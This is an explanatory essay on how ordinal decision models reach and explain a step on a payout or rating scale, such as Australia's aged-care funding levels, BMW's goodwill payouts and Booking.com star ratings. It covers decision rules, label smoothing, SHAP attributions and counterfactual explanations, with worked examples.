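Australia's newest disputes concern people who can see a result but cannot change it. Since November 2025, an algorithm has assigned older people to one of eight levels of funding for care at home, worth A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. According to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, an error of one level can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. Like BMW's, the method relies on experts' estimates of what people needed, and there is no public evidence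 that the designers tested these against how people fared. But the government, against expert advice, removed the power to override the result in order to keep decisions consistent.

People can appeal, but they often do not know what produced their level. A Senate inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The requests show discontent but do not measure the error rate, because satisfied people do not appeal and some dissatisfied people give up. The Senate has passed a bill requiring the tool to support professional judgement instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not passed it at the time of the report. The bill would restore the assessor's authority, but as reported it would not entitle the assessor or the claimant to an explanation.

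The government has moved towards more automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. iTnews reports that a 2026 bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and forming a judgement. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objects that the bill would also make automated decisions harder to review. The Guardian had earlier reported an internal briefing that suggested staff would be unable to amend computer-generated plans. Weeks later, in December 2025, the agency announced its new planning process and promised that "real people who are trained NDIS staff" would always approve the plans (Dubbo Photo News, *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS*).

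Both accounts could be true, since an official might have to approve a plan without being able to change it. With an explanation, the official could then tell a disabled person why the budget was too low, but could not correct it. The calculation is also in dispute. Weisenberger (September 2026) reported in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* that nobody had yet validated the algorithm the government plans to use.

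## How does a model choose a step on an ordered scale?

A system that recommends paying 80% of a labour bill reaches that figure through two calculations. The model first turns the contents of the file into a score or a set of probabilities, and a decision rule then turns that output into one step on the scale. An assessor who asks why the system recommended 80% could be asking about either calculation, but the screen shows only the result.

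### Four ways to model an ordered payout

Developers can treat the eleven goodwill steps as labels with no order, as an image classifier treats "cat" and "lorry". The usual training penalty, cross-entropy, is −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the step the assessor chose. Suppose an assessor granted 50% and the model gave that step a probability of 0.5. The penalty is 0.69 whether the remaining probability lies on 40% or on 0%, so training does not favour near misses over distant ones. The ranked probability score, one of several penalties Haas reviews that take account of the order, compares cumulative probabilities step by step and adds up the squared differences. In this example it is 0.25 if the remaining probability lies on 40%, and 1.25 if it lies on 0%.

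Regression treats the payout as an ordinary number, so the model might output 47.3 and the system would round it to 50%. This respects the order but assumes that the distances between steps are meaningful. That assumption is reasonable for goodwill payouts but poor for the unequal categories of the Dutch fund for victims of violent crime. Regression also gives the assessor only a single number. An output of 50 could come from requests on which every assessor grants 50%, or from requests that half the assessors refuse and the other half pay in full.

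The cumulative logit model, which comes from statistics, keeps the order and still produces a probability for every step:

P(*y* above *k*) = σ(*s* − θ*ₖ*)

Here *y* is the payout and *k* is a step on the scale. The score *s* is a weighted sum of the facts in the file, and a higher score means a stronger request. The thresholds θ*ₖ* rise along the scale, so a request needs a higher score to get beyond 75% than to get beyond 25%. The logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It converts zero into 0.5, so a request whose score equals the threshold for 50% has an even chance of a payout above 50%.

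A simpler scale might have steps of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with invented thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. A request with a score of 0.5 then has a probability of 0.88 of getting more than 0%, 0.73 of getting more than 25%, 0.27 of getting more than 50% and 0.12 of getting more than 75%. Subtracting neighbouring figures gives the probability of each step, so the probability of getting exactly 50% is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. If a complete service history adds 1.2 to the score, the four probabilities rise to 0.96, 0.90, 0.55 and 0.31.

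The model assumes that the service history adds the same 1.2 at every threshold, which multiplies the odds of exceeding each step by the same factor, about 3.3. This is called the proportional odds assumption. Real assessors might instead use the service history to decide whether to pay anything, then hardly consider it when choosing between 75% and 100%. The thresholds are also the same for every file. If two of them are close together, the step between them is always unlikely, so the model can represent the assessors' dislike of 10% and 90%. But it can't represent a dispute that splits assessors over only one kind of defect.

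A more flexible method replaces the formula with a series of yes/no classifiers, each trained to predict whether the payout is above a particular step. Eleven steps need ten classifiers, and a fact can matter much more to one classifier than to another. But classifiers trained separately can contradict each other. If one gives a probability of 0.40 that the payout is above 50%, and another gives 0.45 that it is above 60%, subtraction gives the 60% step a probability of −0.05. One common method replaces the negative number with zero.

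Kornilova and Bernardi (2021), in *Mining the Stars*, compared all four methods on a similar problem. They wanted to give star ratings to holiday homes on Booking.com, few of which had official ones, so they inferred most of their training labels from the hotels that the same guests had chosen. Linear regression did worse than always guessing the most common rating, no matter how they converted its output into stars. The average error in stars, counting each rating level equally, was 1.08 for the cumulative logit model, 0.88 for decision trees that ignored the order, and 0.63 for the same kind of trees arranged as yes/no classifiers. The advantage of using the order was much less clear on homes with official ratings from experts, where arranging the trees in this way reduced the error only from 0.96 to 0.92, and the cumulative logit model's error was also 0.96.

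Kornilova and Bernardi avoid contradictions by starting at the bottom of the scale and moving up until a classifier outputs "no". This also identifies the classifier that separates the chosen rating from the one below, which they wanted for their explanations. A model that ignores the order might attribute a two-star rating to the lack of a spa, which would be correct but useless to the owner of a modest flat who wants to reach three stars.

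### How BMW's model reaches a percentage

BMW's model combines yes/no classification with regression. Haas and Hüllermeier argued that refusing a request, paying part of it and paying all of it differ in kind as well as in amount. The model's first layer therefore chooses among no payment, partial payment and full payment. If the result is partial payment, a second layer computes a percentage, which the system rounds to a step between 10% and 90%. This division also helps with training, because steps such as 40% are so rare in the records that an ordinary classifier might predict them poorly in order to do better on 0% and 100%. Grouped together, the partial payouts form a class of reasonable size.

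The first layer uses a single classifier twice, to determine whether the payout should be more than nothing and whether it should be more than partial. The system counts the positive outputs. None means no payment, one means partial payment and two mean full payment.

The penalty tables for the customer-friendly and cost-conscious versions encode the company's policy. In the customer-friendly table, the penalty is 30 points for recommending nothing when the assessor paid in full, and 10 for recommending full payment when the assessor paid nothing. The cost-conscious table reverses these two figures. The penalties determine how much each past file counts in training. For a file that the assessor paid in full, the customer-friendly penalties are 30 for no payment, 10 for partial payment and 0 for full payment. The file therefore has a weight of 20 (30 − 10) when the classifier learns to separate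 some payment from none, and 10 (10 − 0) when it learns to separate full from partial payment. In the cost-conscious version, the same file has a weight of only 5 in each case.

Because these weights affect training, the classifier's outputs reflect both what assessors did in the past and which mistakes the company would rather avoid. If the customer-friendly version gives a probability of 0.6 that a request deserves more than nothing, that does not mean assessors paid something on 60% of similar requests.

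Agreement averaged 89%, with some variation between markets. For labour, the first layer matched the assessors on 85.7% of requests in the largest market and 92.6% in the best one. For parts, agreement ranged from 86.9% to 94.9%. The average error on partial payouts varied more, from about 1 percentage point for labour in one market to about 7 in another.

How often a model agrees with assessors also reveals little about which policy it follows. In the market where Haas and Hüllermeier compared the two versions on parts, the test data contained 1,462 requests. The customer-friendly version matched the assessors' category on 1,321 of them (90%) and the cost-conscious version on 1,332 (91%). But among the 556 requests that assessors had paid in full, the customer-friendly version recommended paying nothing on 2 and the cost-conscious version on 11.

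Two features of this design could mislead an assessor. The system never recommends more than the dealer requested, so if the dealer asked for 60% and the system recommends 60%, the cap may be the whole reason. A list of influential facts such as mileage and age would omit the cap. The two layers can also produce sudden jumps. A slightly lower mileage might move a request from partial to full payment, raising the recommendation from 50% to 100% and skipping the steps between.

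### The same probabilities can justify different payouts

A decision rule can matter as much as the model. In an invented request on the five-step scale, a model gives these probabilities: 0.35 for 0%, 0.05 for 25%, 0.25 for 50%, 0.05 for 75% and 0.30 for 100%. The most probable step is 0%. The median is 50%, the step at which the running total of the probabilities passes one half. The mean is 47.5%, which the system would have to round to the nearest step, 50%. On the labour bill in Haas's example, the choice of rule determines whether the payout is nothing or about €575.

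Each rule is best for a particular loss, a measure of how bad an error is. Zero-one loss treats every wrong step as equally bad. Absolute error is the distance from the right step, and squared error is the square of that distance, which gives large errors the most weight. *Remarks on Loss Function of Threshold Method for Ordinal Regression Problem* (2024) lists these three and adds a tolerant loss, which ignores errors up to a chosen size. The table shows the average loss for each possible recommendation in the invented case. It takes the assessor's decision as the right step, and the tolerant loss ignores errors of one step.

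| Recommendation | Zero-one loss | Absolute error (points) | Squared error | Tolerant loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.65 | 47.5 | 3,937.5 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.95 | 40.0 | 2,187.5 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 35.0 | 1,687.5 | 0.65 |
| 75% | 0.95 | 42.5 | 2,437.5 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 52.5 | 4,437.5 | 0.65 |

Zero-one loss is lowest at 0%, the most probable step. *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* (Gneiting, 2017) shows that, under mild assumptions, this is the only loss for which the most probable step is always the best choice. It suits problems where a near miss is as bad as any other miss, which isn't really the case for a repair bill. Absolute error is lowest at the median, and squared error would be lowest at the mean, 47.5%, if the system could pay that percentage. *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods* (2014) uses both relationships to prove that certain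 training methods lead to the best possible predictions.

The tolerant loss gives the oddest recommendation, 25%. The model assigns that payout a very low probability, but the loss is lowest there because 25% is within one step of both 0% and 50%. An assessor who looked for past cases to support the recommendation would find almost none.

So far, paying too much has been as bad as paying too little. If the company decides that each percentage point of underpayment is twice as bad as a point of overpayment, the recommendation with the lowest average penalty is 75%. If it decides that overpayment is twice as bad, the recommendation is 0%. The margins are narrow in both cases. The car, the customer and the model's probabilities are the same throughout, so an explanation that covered only the facts in the file could not account for the difference.

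The same choice arises with the cumulative logit model. *Prédiction optimale pour un modèle ordinal à covariables fonctionnelles* (2025) sets out two rules for one such ordinal model. The first picks the most probable step, and the second picks the step whose thresholds lie on either side of the score. In the earlier example, the complete service history raised the score to 1.7. The most probable step is still 50%, with a probability of 0.35. But 1.7 lies between the thresholds of 1.5 and 2.5, so the second rule gives 75%. That step is also the median, since the logistic function makes the probability of being above a threshold greater than one half whenever the score exceeds that threshold.

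Counting the "yes" outputs of yes/no classifiers also gives the median, if each classifier outputs "yes" above a probability of one half and training weighted every file equally. In the invented case, the probabilities of exceeding the first four steps are 0.65, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.30. Two are above one half, so the recommendation is two steps up from the bottom, at 50%.

### What assessors' habits do to the probabilities

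When Haas trained a standard classifier on goodwill decisions, he found patterns similar to a set of probabilities with peaks at 0%, 50% and 100%. Some of the classifier's predictions had peaks at opposite ends of the scale. Many methods for ordered data assume that the distribution should be unimodal, meaning that it has a single peak. For example, if a model that estimates age from a photograph gives the highest probability to "young adult", then "teenager" and "adult" should come next, and "senior" should be very unlikely.

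The assumption makes sense for age because age is a continuous quantity divided into groups. Following the statistician J. A. Anderson, Haas distinguishes such scales from those on which a person gives a judgement, such as pain ratings or goodwill payouts. If one assessor would refuse a request and another would pay it in full, 50% may not seem a good answer to either of them.

Two peaks can appear even when assessors agree. Suppose they consistently refused one group of requests and paid another in full because of what the dealers' comments said. The model can't use those comments, so similar files would have opposite payouts, and the model would spread its probability in the same way.

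The heavy use of 0% and 100% also has more than one possible explanation. Haas treats it as a bias towards absolute judgements, and notes that raters in other fields often do the opposite and crowd towards the middle. But a company could have good reasons to pay some requests in full and refuse others, and there is no answer key to show how many extreme payouts were mistakes. The evidence that assessors round is stronger. Mileage, age and cost vary gradually, so it is hard to see why so many requests deserve exactly 50% and so few deserve 40% or 60%. Haas suggests that assessors choose a midpoint because it takes less thought.

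Policy changes add to the problem. Haas plotted the average payout for each fortnight in two markets and found that it changed over time. If assessors agreed with each other throughout but became stricter halfway through, a model trained on the whole period may find two peaks.

### Softening the labels

If an assessor's 50% may really have been a rounded 40% or 60%, the training data overstate how certain it was. Unimodal label smoothing reduces that certainty before training begins. It replaces the single payout in each file with a set of probabilities that peaks at the granted step and falls away on both sides. Haas and Hüllermeier give the example of a 50% payout that becomes 0.05 for 30%, 0.2 for 40%, 0.5 for 50%, 0.2 for 60% and 0.05 for 70%. The general formula for the new probability of step *k* is:

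*q*ₖ = (1 − α) · [*k* = *y*] + α · *u*ₖ

The bracket equals 1 for the step the assessor granted and 0 for every other step. α, between 0 and 1, controls how much probability is redistributed, and *u*ₖ is the share of this redistributed probability that goes to step *k*. Ordinary label smoothing spreads it equally over all steps, so 0% and 40% would be equally plausible alternatives to 50%. The unimodal version favours neighbouring steps. Haas and Hüllermeier base it on the geometric distribution, in which probability shrinks by a constant factor with each step away from the peak.

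Developers can smooth some steps more than others, for example to weaken the influence of payouts that assessors overuse. Haas and Hüllermeier propose one method that sets the amount of smoothing by how common each payout is, and another that uses time to deal with changes in policy. Developers can also move probability in one direction only. Moving it towards higher payouts makes the model more generous to customers, so developers can use smoothing to set policy as well as to make corrections.

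Haas and Hüllermeier tested the method on four sets of goodwill data and concluded that it was effective. Haas adds that the method has since worked on image data, and that other researchers found similar smoothing made models less sensitive to wrong labels. Such tests can show that a model predicts well, but they are less suited to showing that it has lost a bias. If a smoothed model recommends 60% where an assessor rounded to 50%, a comparison with the old decision counts this as an error, even if the assessor would have chosen 60% after more thought.

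Smoothing can also hide how assessors behaved. Suppose the probabilities in the invented five-step case match past decisions exactly, and developers move 20% of each label's probability to each neighbouring step. A model that learned the new labels perfectly would give 0.29 for 0%, 0.15 for 25%, 0.17 for 50%, 0.14 for 75% and 0.25 for 100%. The most probable step and the median would stay the same, but the combined probability of 25% and 75% would rise from 0.10 to 0.29. Someone who read the new probabilities as a record of past decisions would think that assessors had granted one of those two payouts on 29% of such requests, when they had done so on only 10%.

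Stricter methods force the model's output into a single peak. In this case the peak would probably fall near 50%, and the assessor would see no sign that most past decisions had been 0% or 100%. Haas reports that training penalties favouring a single peak made measures of the model's uncertainty less reliable on standard test data. For controversial decisions, he suggests giving the label two peaks instead. That would preserve the disagreement, but somebody would first have to identify the controversial files.

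### Five things an explanation could be about

An assessor who has settled on 50% and sees a recommendation of 80% could receive an explanation of any of the following:

- The score: which facts in the file strengthened or weakened the request, and by how much.
- The thresholds: how strong a request must be to earn each payout, and how close this one came to the next step.
- The probabilities: whether most of the probability lay near 80% or was split between distant steps.
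- The decision rule: why those probabilities led to 80%, given the company's penalties for paying too much or too little and the cap at the dealer's request.
- The training labels: which past decisions the model learned from, and how developers had weighted or smoothed them.

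## What do feature attributions say about a step on the scale?

A feature attribution divides one number the model produced for a file among the facts in that file. If the system recommends 80% of a labour bill, the attribution might assign 30 points to low mileage and 20 to a complete service history. An assessor can't interpret those points without knowing the starting figure they were added to and which of the model's numbers the method divided. BMW and Booking.com both used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides the number using a method from game theory.

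### Dividing a payout among the facts

The effect of one fact can depend on another, which makes a payout hard to divide between them. Suppose a model recommends 30% for a car with ordinary mileage and gaps in its service history. Low mileage alone would raise this to 50%, a complete history alone would raise it to 40%, and both together would raise it to 80%. If mileage is counted first, it adds 20 points and the history adds 30. If the history is counted first, it adds 10 points and mileage adds 40. Neither order is more correct, so the Shapley value averages the two. Mileage gets 30 points and the history gets 20, which add up to the full 50-point increase.

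Lloyd Shapley proposed this average in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For a file with *m* facts, the Shapley value of fact *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of facts that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of facts in the set. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the facts in *S* are known, so the second bracket is the amount that fact *i* adds to that set. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) equivalently describes the result as the average change in output when fact *i* is added, if the facts are added one at a time in random order. The fraction in the formula is the probability that exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*, which is always one half when there are two facts.

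Most trained models cannot run with facts missing. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP to apply Shapley values to such models. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines SHAP as keeping the facts in *S* and filling in the rest with values from background files, usually the training data or a sample of it. *v*(*S*) is the model's average output over these mixed files. Another version averages only over files that match the case on the facts in *S*. The two versions can give different results when facts tend to go together, as age and mileage do.

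The number of sets doubles with every additional fact. BMW's model uses 26 facts, which make about 67 million sets, so Haas and colleagues used an approximation called Kernel SHAP. It tries a sample of the sets and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to sets that contain very few of the facts or nearly all of them, because these show the effect of a single fact most clearly. An explanation took up to 25 seconds with 3,000 samples, which was acceptable because the system could compute it before an assessor opened the file. A faster method, TreeSHAP, exists for models made of decision trees, but BMW's model has two layers of trees with further calculations between them, so Haas and colleagues needed a method that works with any model.

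### The contributions start from an average request

SHAP contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for a file and the baseline, which is the model's average output over the background files. An assessor who has settled on 50% wants to know why the system recommends 80% instead, but SHAP explains why it recommends 80% rather than the baseline.

If the average recommendation is 60%, the contributions to an 80% recommendation add up to +20 points. In a more generous market with an average of 85%, the contributions to the same recommendation for the same car add up to −5 points, so at least one fact has to count against the customer.

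Developers can choose a more useful baseline. Albini and colleagues describe a variant of SHAP whose background contains only cases that received a different decision. A carmaker could similarly use files for which the system recommended 50%. The contributions would then add up to the 30-point difference between the assessor and the system.

The baseline matters even for a readable model. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows that for a simple classifier that adds up a separate contribution from each fact, the Shapley values equal these contributions apart from a fixed shift. The same is true of a points table. Idaho's formula subtracted $3,190.68 from K.C.'s care budget for her age. If the average claimant had lost $2,000 for age, SHAP would attribute −$1,190.68 to hers. Both figures are correct, but she could find only the first in the state's spreadsheet.

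*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME a year before SHAP. LIME does not need an average request. It makes many altered copies of the file, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and they describe how the output responds to small changes to this file. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) points out that, unlike SHAP contributions, these coefficients need not add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. Haas and colleagues preferred SHAP for its mathematical properties.

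### One fact with five different contributions

A model that recommends a payout produces several numbers along the way, and SHAP can divide any of them among the input features. Suppose a cumulative logit model has five payout steps, with thresholds of −0.619, −0.405, 0.619 and 0.847. A request with a score of 0 has the same probabilities as the earlier invented case: 0.35 for 0%, 0.05 for 25%, 0.25 for 50%, 0.05 for 75% and 0.30 for 100%. A complete service history adds 1 to the score, which changes these probabilities to about 0.165, 0.032, 0.209, 0.056 and 0.538, in the same order.

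If the baseline is the same request with gaps in its service history, only one fact differs, so that fact's Shapley value is the change in the output.

| Output that SHAP explains | With gaps in the history | With a complete history | Contribution of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Probability of exactly 50% | 0.25 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Probability of more than 50% | 0.35 | 0.59 | +0.24 |
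| Mean payout | 47.5% | 69.3% | about +22 points |
| Recommended step (the median) | 50% | 100% | +50 points |

The complete service history strengthened the customer's request, and 50% became less probable because 100% became much more probable. An assessor who had settled on 50% and saw the contribution of −0.04 in the second row would probably conclude, wrongly, that the history had counted against the customer.

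A step in the middle of the scale can lose probability whether a request becomes stronger or weaker. If a fact took 1 off this request's score, the probability of exactly 50% would also fall, from 0.25 to 0.19, so a good fact and a bad fact would both have negative contributions. On a much weaker request, with a score of −2, the complete history would raise the probability of exactly 50% from 0.10 to 0.19. The model treats the service history the same way in both cases, but the sign of its contribution depends on the request's starting score.

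According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), LIME in its original form explains the probability of a single class. A developer who treated each payout step as a class could therefore easily make the mistake of explaining the probability of a payout of exactly 50%.

Combining the steps does not necessarily help. The signed changes in the five probabilities always sum to zero, since whatever one step gains the others lose. *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (2023) handles several classes by computing a Shapley value for each and adding up the absolute values. Applied here, this would give the service history a total of 0.49, which would show the assessor that the history mattered but not whether it helped.

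The other rows have the right sign, but each has a drawback. The contribution to the score is the same for every request, but an assessor can't translate +1 into money. The contribution to the mean is in percentage points of the bill, but a system that uses the median never recommends the mean. The contribution to the recommended step describes what the assessor sees, but it changes only in jumps. A fact that added 0.3 to the score would leave the median at 50%, so its contribution would be zero even though it made a higher payout more likely.

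Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up contributions in this way, only one has a certain set of desirable properties. Kumar and Chandran (2021) show in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* that even with this method, a recommendation can have more than one correct attribution, depending on which output is explained. They simulated a million cases for a yes/no model with two facts, one of which varied twice as much as the other, and compared the Shapley values for the log-odds (the equivalent of the score here), the probability and the final decision. A fact's contribution to the log-odds had the opposite sign from its contribution to the probability in 6.5% of cases, and from its contribution to the decision in 21.6%. The most important fact also differed between the log-odds and the decision in about 7% of cases.

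In one of their examples, two facts about a loan applicant each add 0.1 to a score that has to reach zero. Both add the same amount, but the first contributes more to the decision because it varies widely between applicants and the second hardly varies. Once the bank knows the first fact, the second is very unlikely to push the score below zero, but if the bank knows only the second, the decision is still open.

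The simulated facts were independent and followed a bell curve, so the percentages would not carry over to goodwill files, but the problem would. It also affects the global explanations that policy specialists might use, in which developers rank facts by their average absolute Shapley value over many files. In another of Kumar and Chandran's simulations, one fact had 5 times as much influence as the other on the log-odds but 6.4 times as much on the probability.

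Kumar and Chandran advise explaining whichever output the organisation uses. For a payout scale, that would be the recommended step, which changes in jumps. But an assessor who has settled on 50% and sees a higher recommendation disagrees with the system about whether the payout should be above 50%. The probability of a payout above 50% is a better output to explain because it addresses that disagreement and, in this model, always rises when a fact strengthens the request.

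### How Booking.com explained its star ratings

Kornilova and Bernardi had to explain their star ratings to the owners of holiday homes. They used four yes/no classifiers to predict whether a home belongs above one, two, three and four stars. A home that gets "yes", "yes" and then "no" receives three stars.

To explain the rating, the system uses only the last classifier that output "yes", which Kornilova and Bernardi call the responsible classifier. For a three-star home, this is "above two stars". The system computes SHAP values for that classifier, ranks the home's features by them, and presents the list to the owner as what separates the home from lower-rated homes. No classifier outputs "yes" for a one-star home, so the system uses the "above one star" classifier.

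In one example, a home had a 0.98 probability of deserving more than two stars and a 0.14 probability of deserving more than three. The main features in its favour were a dishwasher, an electric kettle, cable and satellite channels, and a hair dryer, while its non-feather pillows counted slightly against it. The explanation for a five-star home listed a swimming pool, daily maid service, a safe and a spa. Explanations list the spa only where it helps to separate one rating from the next.

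The owners' descriptions caused another problem, because owners of five-star villas often don't bother to list a hair dryer, so a model could learn that having one lowers the rating. Kornilova and Bernardi prevented this by training the classifiers under a constraint that adding a facility could never lower a home's rating. Because the constraint changed the model itself, the explanations still described what the model computed. The constraint also slightly reduced the average error, from 0.63 to 0.60 stars on homes with inferred ratings and from 0.92 to 0.90 on homes with official ones. A carmaker could require that a complete service history never lower a payout, but it would have to decide as a matter of policy which facts to treat this way.

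To make suggestions, the system uses the next classifier up. It adds each missing facility to the three-star home in turn, calculates how much the probability of more than three stars rises, and suggests the facilities that raise it most. An owner might learn that the dishwasher helped to earn the third star and that a barbecue would help towards the fourth.

Booking.com tested the explanations on 200,000 homes for four weeks. Owners who saw them added rooms to their listings 1.4% more often than owners who saw only the rating, and added amenities 0.17% more often. Complaints to customer service did not increase, and when a survey asked whether the information was helpful, 72.3% of the answers were positive. In a separate test on 30,000 homes, the suggestions increased changes to amenities by 19%. Kornilova and Bernardi conclude that the explanations were relevant and effective. The edits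 show that owners responded to the page, but not that they understood their rating, because an owner who wants more stars has a reason to list more facilities either way.

To suit an assessor, the method should start from the assessor's figure instead of the system's. Booking.com could start from the system's rating because the owner had not chosen one first. If a goodwill model had a classifier for each step and recommended 80%, the responsible classifier would be "above 70%". Its attributions would explain why the system recommends 80% and not 70%, which is of little use to an assessor who chose 50%. That assessor needs an explanation of the "above 50%" classifier. The two explanations could differ considerably if developers had trained the classifiers separately, since the service history might be the main reason a request passes 50% and the type of defect the main reason it passes 70%.

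### When the model has several stages

BMW's model uses one layer to choose between no, partial and full payment, and another to set the percentage for partial payments, so it has no "above 50%" classifier to explain. Haas and colleagues applied Kernel SHAP to the model's final prediction, with separate explanations for labour and parts. A positive contribution therefore means a higher payout, which avoids the misleading signs, but the contributions combine the effects of both layers.

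Suppose the baseline request would receive a partial payout of 40%. If the car were newer, the partial payout would be 50%. If it had low mileage, the first layer would choose full payment regardless of age. For a newer car with low mileage, the system recommends 100%, and the Shapley values are 55 points for mileage and 5 for age. But age affects only the second layer, which the system did not use for this request. The 5 points come from averaging over hypothetical requests in which it did. The attribution is mathematically correct, but an assessor who reads that the car's age helped to earn full payment will misunderstand how the system handled the request.

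Contributions can also change abruptly. Kumar and Chandran found that the Shapley values for a yes/no decision jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical cases on either side of it can have very different explanations. The boundary between partial and full payment in BMW's model could have the same effect.

The system caps its recommendation at the dealer's request, so developers must choose whether to explain the figure before or after the cap. If the two layers produce 90% and the dealer asked for 60%, the system recommends 60%. If developers apply SHAP to the 90%, the explanation will add up to 30 points more than the recommendation on the screen. If they use the capped figure instead, the dealer's request becomes one of the contributing facts, and the car's merits seem to matter less. It would be clearer to explain the 90% and add a sentence saying that the dealer's request limited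 the payout.

The layers could have separate explanations too. One list would give the reasons for choosing partial payment, and another the reasons for the percentage. The assessor would have more to read, but each list would describe a calculation the system used for this request.

### Turning contributions into sentences

Haas and colleagues designed two ways to put the contributions into words. The simpler one keeps the positive contributions in the top 15% and the negative ones in the bottom 15%, or about four of the 26 facts on each side. It groups them by sign, puts the largest first in each group, and adds the recommendation. The other, which BMW's staff later preferred, contrasts the facts that support the dealer's request with those that count against it, and compares the recommendation with the request.

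Suppose the average recommendation is 60%. Low mileage adds 18 points, a complete service history adds 12, the car's age subtracts 13, and the other facts together add 3, which gives a recommendation of 80%. The text might read: "The dealer requested 100%, and the recommendation is 80%. Low mileage and a complete service history support the request, but the car's age counts against full payment."

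This text leaves out the size of each contribution, a limitation that Haas and colleagues acknowledge. The wording would be the same if mileage had contributed 29 points and the service history 1. An assessor who discovers that the service history is wrong would want to know how many points it contributed, since the error hardly matters if it was only 1.

The text also leaves out the baseline. The −13 means that the car's age lowered the figure compared with the background files, but "The car's age speaks against full payment" sounds like a judgement about this car. If the program recalculates the 15% cut-offs for each request, it will list several "most influential" facts even when none of them moved the recommendation by more than a point.

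A slightly longer text could avoid these problems: "The average recommendation is 60%. Compared with that, low mileage added about 18 points and a complete service history about 12, while the car's age took off about 13." The program could also leave out facts that contributed fewer than a set number of points.

### What the contributions leave open

SHAP attributions show how much each fact contributed to the difference between this output and the average output. An assessor can use them to check whether the system relied on a fact that is wrong in the file, but they do not show whether a fact should have had that much influence.

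A contribution also doesn't measure how much the recommendation would change if the fact changed. In the first example, low mileage received 30 of the 50 points. If the car had ordinary mileage, the recommendation would fall by 40 points, from 80% to 40%, because the service history adds less to it without the low mileage.

Albini and colleagues give a yes/no example that can be adapted to goodwill. Suppose a payout above 50% requires a complete service history and either a recent car or both low mileage and no earlier claims. If a request meets all four conditions and the baseline meets none, the Shapley values are 7/12 for the service history, 3/12 for the recent car, and 1/12 each for the low mileage and the lack of earlier claims. The car's age gets a quarter of the credit, but the payout would still have been above 50% with an older car, because the request also met the other three conditions.

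## What do counterfactuals, past cases and readable models add?

A counterfactual explanation avoids the confusion over the car's age in the last example because it identifies a change that would have altered the payout. For that request, a gap in the service history would reduce the payout to 50% or less, and no other single change would do so.

### Searching for the smallest change

Ehyaei, Shirali and Samadi (2024), in *Collective Counterfactual Explanations via Optimal Transport*, define the search for an applicant whom a bank has refused a loan. Write *x* for the applicant's file and *x*′ for an altered version of it. The counterfactual is the altered file that solves this problem:

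minimise *c*(*x*, *x*′) over all *x*′ in *A*, subject to *h*(*x*′) = 1

The function *c* measures how difficult the change is, and *h* equals 1 when the bank's model approves the loan. *A* is the set of feasible changes. For example, it can exclude changes to birthplace and allow age to go up but not down.

A payout scale has several boundaries instead of one. Ehyaei and colleagues extend the definition to loans of different sizes, with a separate classifier for each amount. They assume that anyone who qualifies for a large loan also qualifies for every smaller one. The search then finds the smallest change that would secure a given amount. For goodwill, it would find the smallest change that brings the recommendation to at least a given step. Every file that earns at least 80% also earns at least 70%, so reaching 80% can never take a smaller change than reaching 70%. Separately trained classifiers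 can give inconsistent results that break this rule. Ehyaei and colleagues ran their simulations on synthetic data with yes/no outcomes.

The earlier five-step example shows how the search works. Its thresholds were −1.5, −0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and a request with a score of 0.5 received 50% under the median rule. A complete service history adds 1.2 to the score. Suppose also that each 10,000 km driven subtracts 0.2.

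| Change in the recommendation | Condition | Changes that would achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| One step up | At least 75% | A complete service history, or just over 50,000 km less |
| Full payment | 100% | A complete service history and just over 40,000 km less |
| One step down | At most 25% | Just over 50,000 km more |

The first row holds only for the median rule, because the most probable step is still 50% with a complete service history. The program therefore has to run the whole system, including the decision rule and the cap at the dealer's request, on each altered file.

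The search can aim for a particular step or for at least that step, and the choice affects what it finds. Sandra Wachter and colleagues formalised counterfactual explanations in 2017, using a formula that *P2CE* (Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) sets out. It minimises λ · (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *c*(*x*, *x*′), where *f*(*x*′) is the output for the altered file, *y*′ is the desired output, and λ sets how heavily a miss counts. If the target is 60%, this formula penalises a change that raises the payout to 100%. BMW's model can jump from partial to full payment, so there may be no small change that leads to exactly 60%. A search for "at least 60%" would still find an answer, and the screen could add that the recommendation would then be 100%.

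### Which changes make sense when the facts are fixed?

In lending, the cost *c* stands for the applicant's effort, which differs from person to person. Chen, Lin and colleagues warn in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) that asking each applicant for these costs may be much harder than making the prediction.

An assessor isn't planning to change the car, so a counterfactual search should rank possible changes by how likely the file is to be wrong or incomplete on each point, rather than by effort. It would then try adding a missing service entry, which the dealer could confirm by phone, before trying a different engine.

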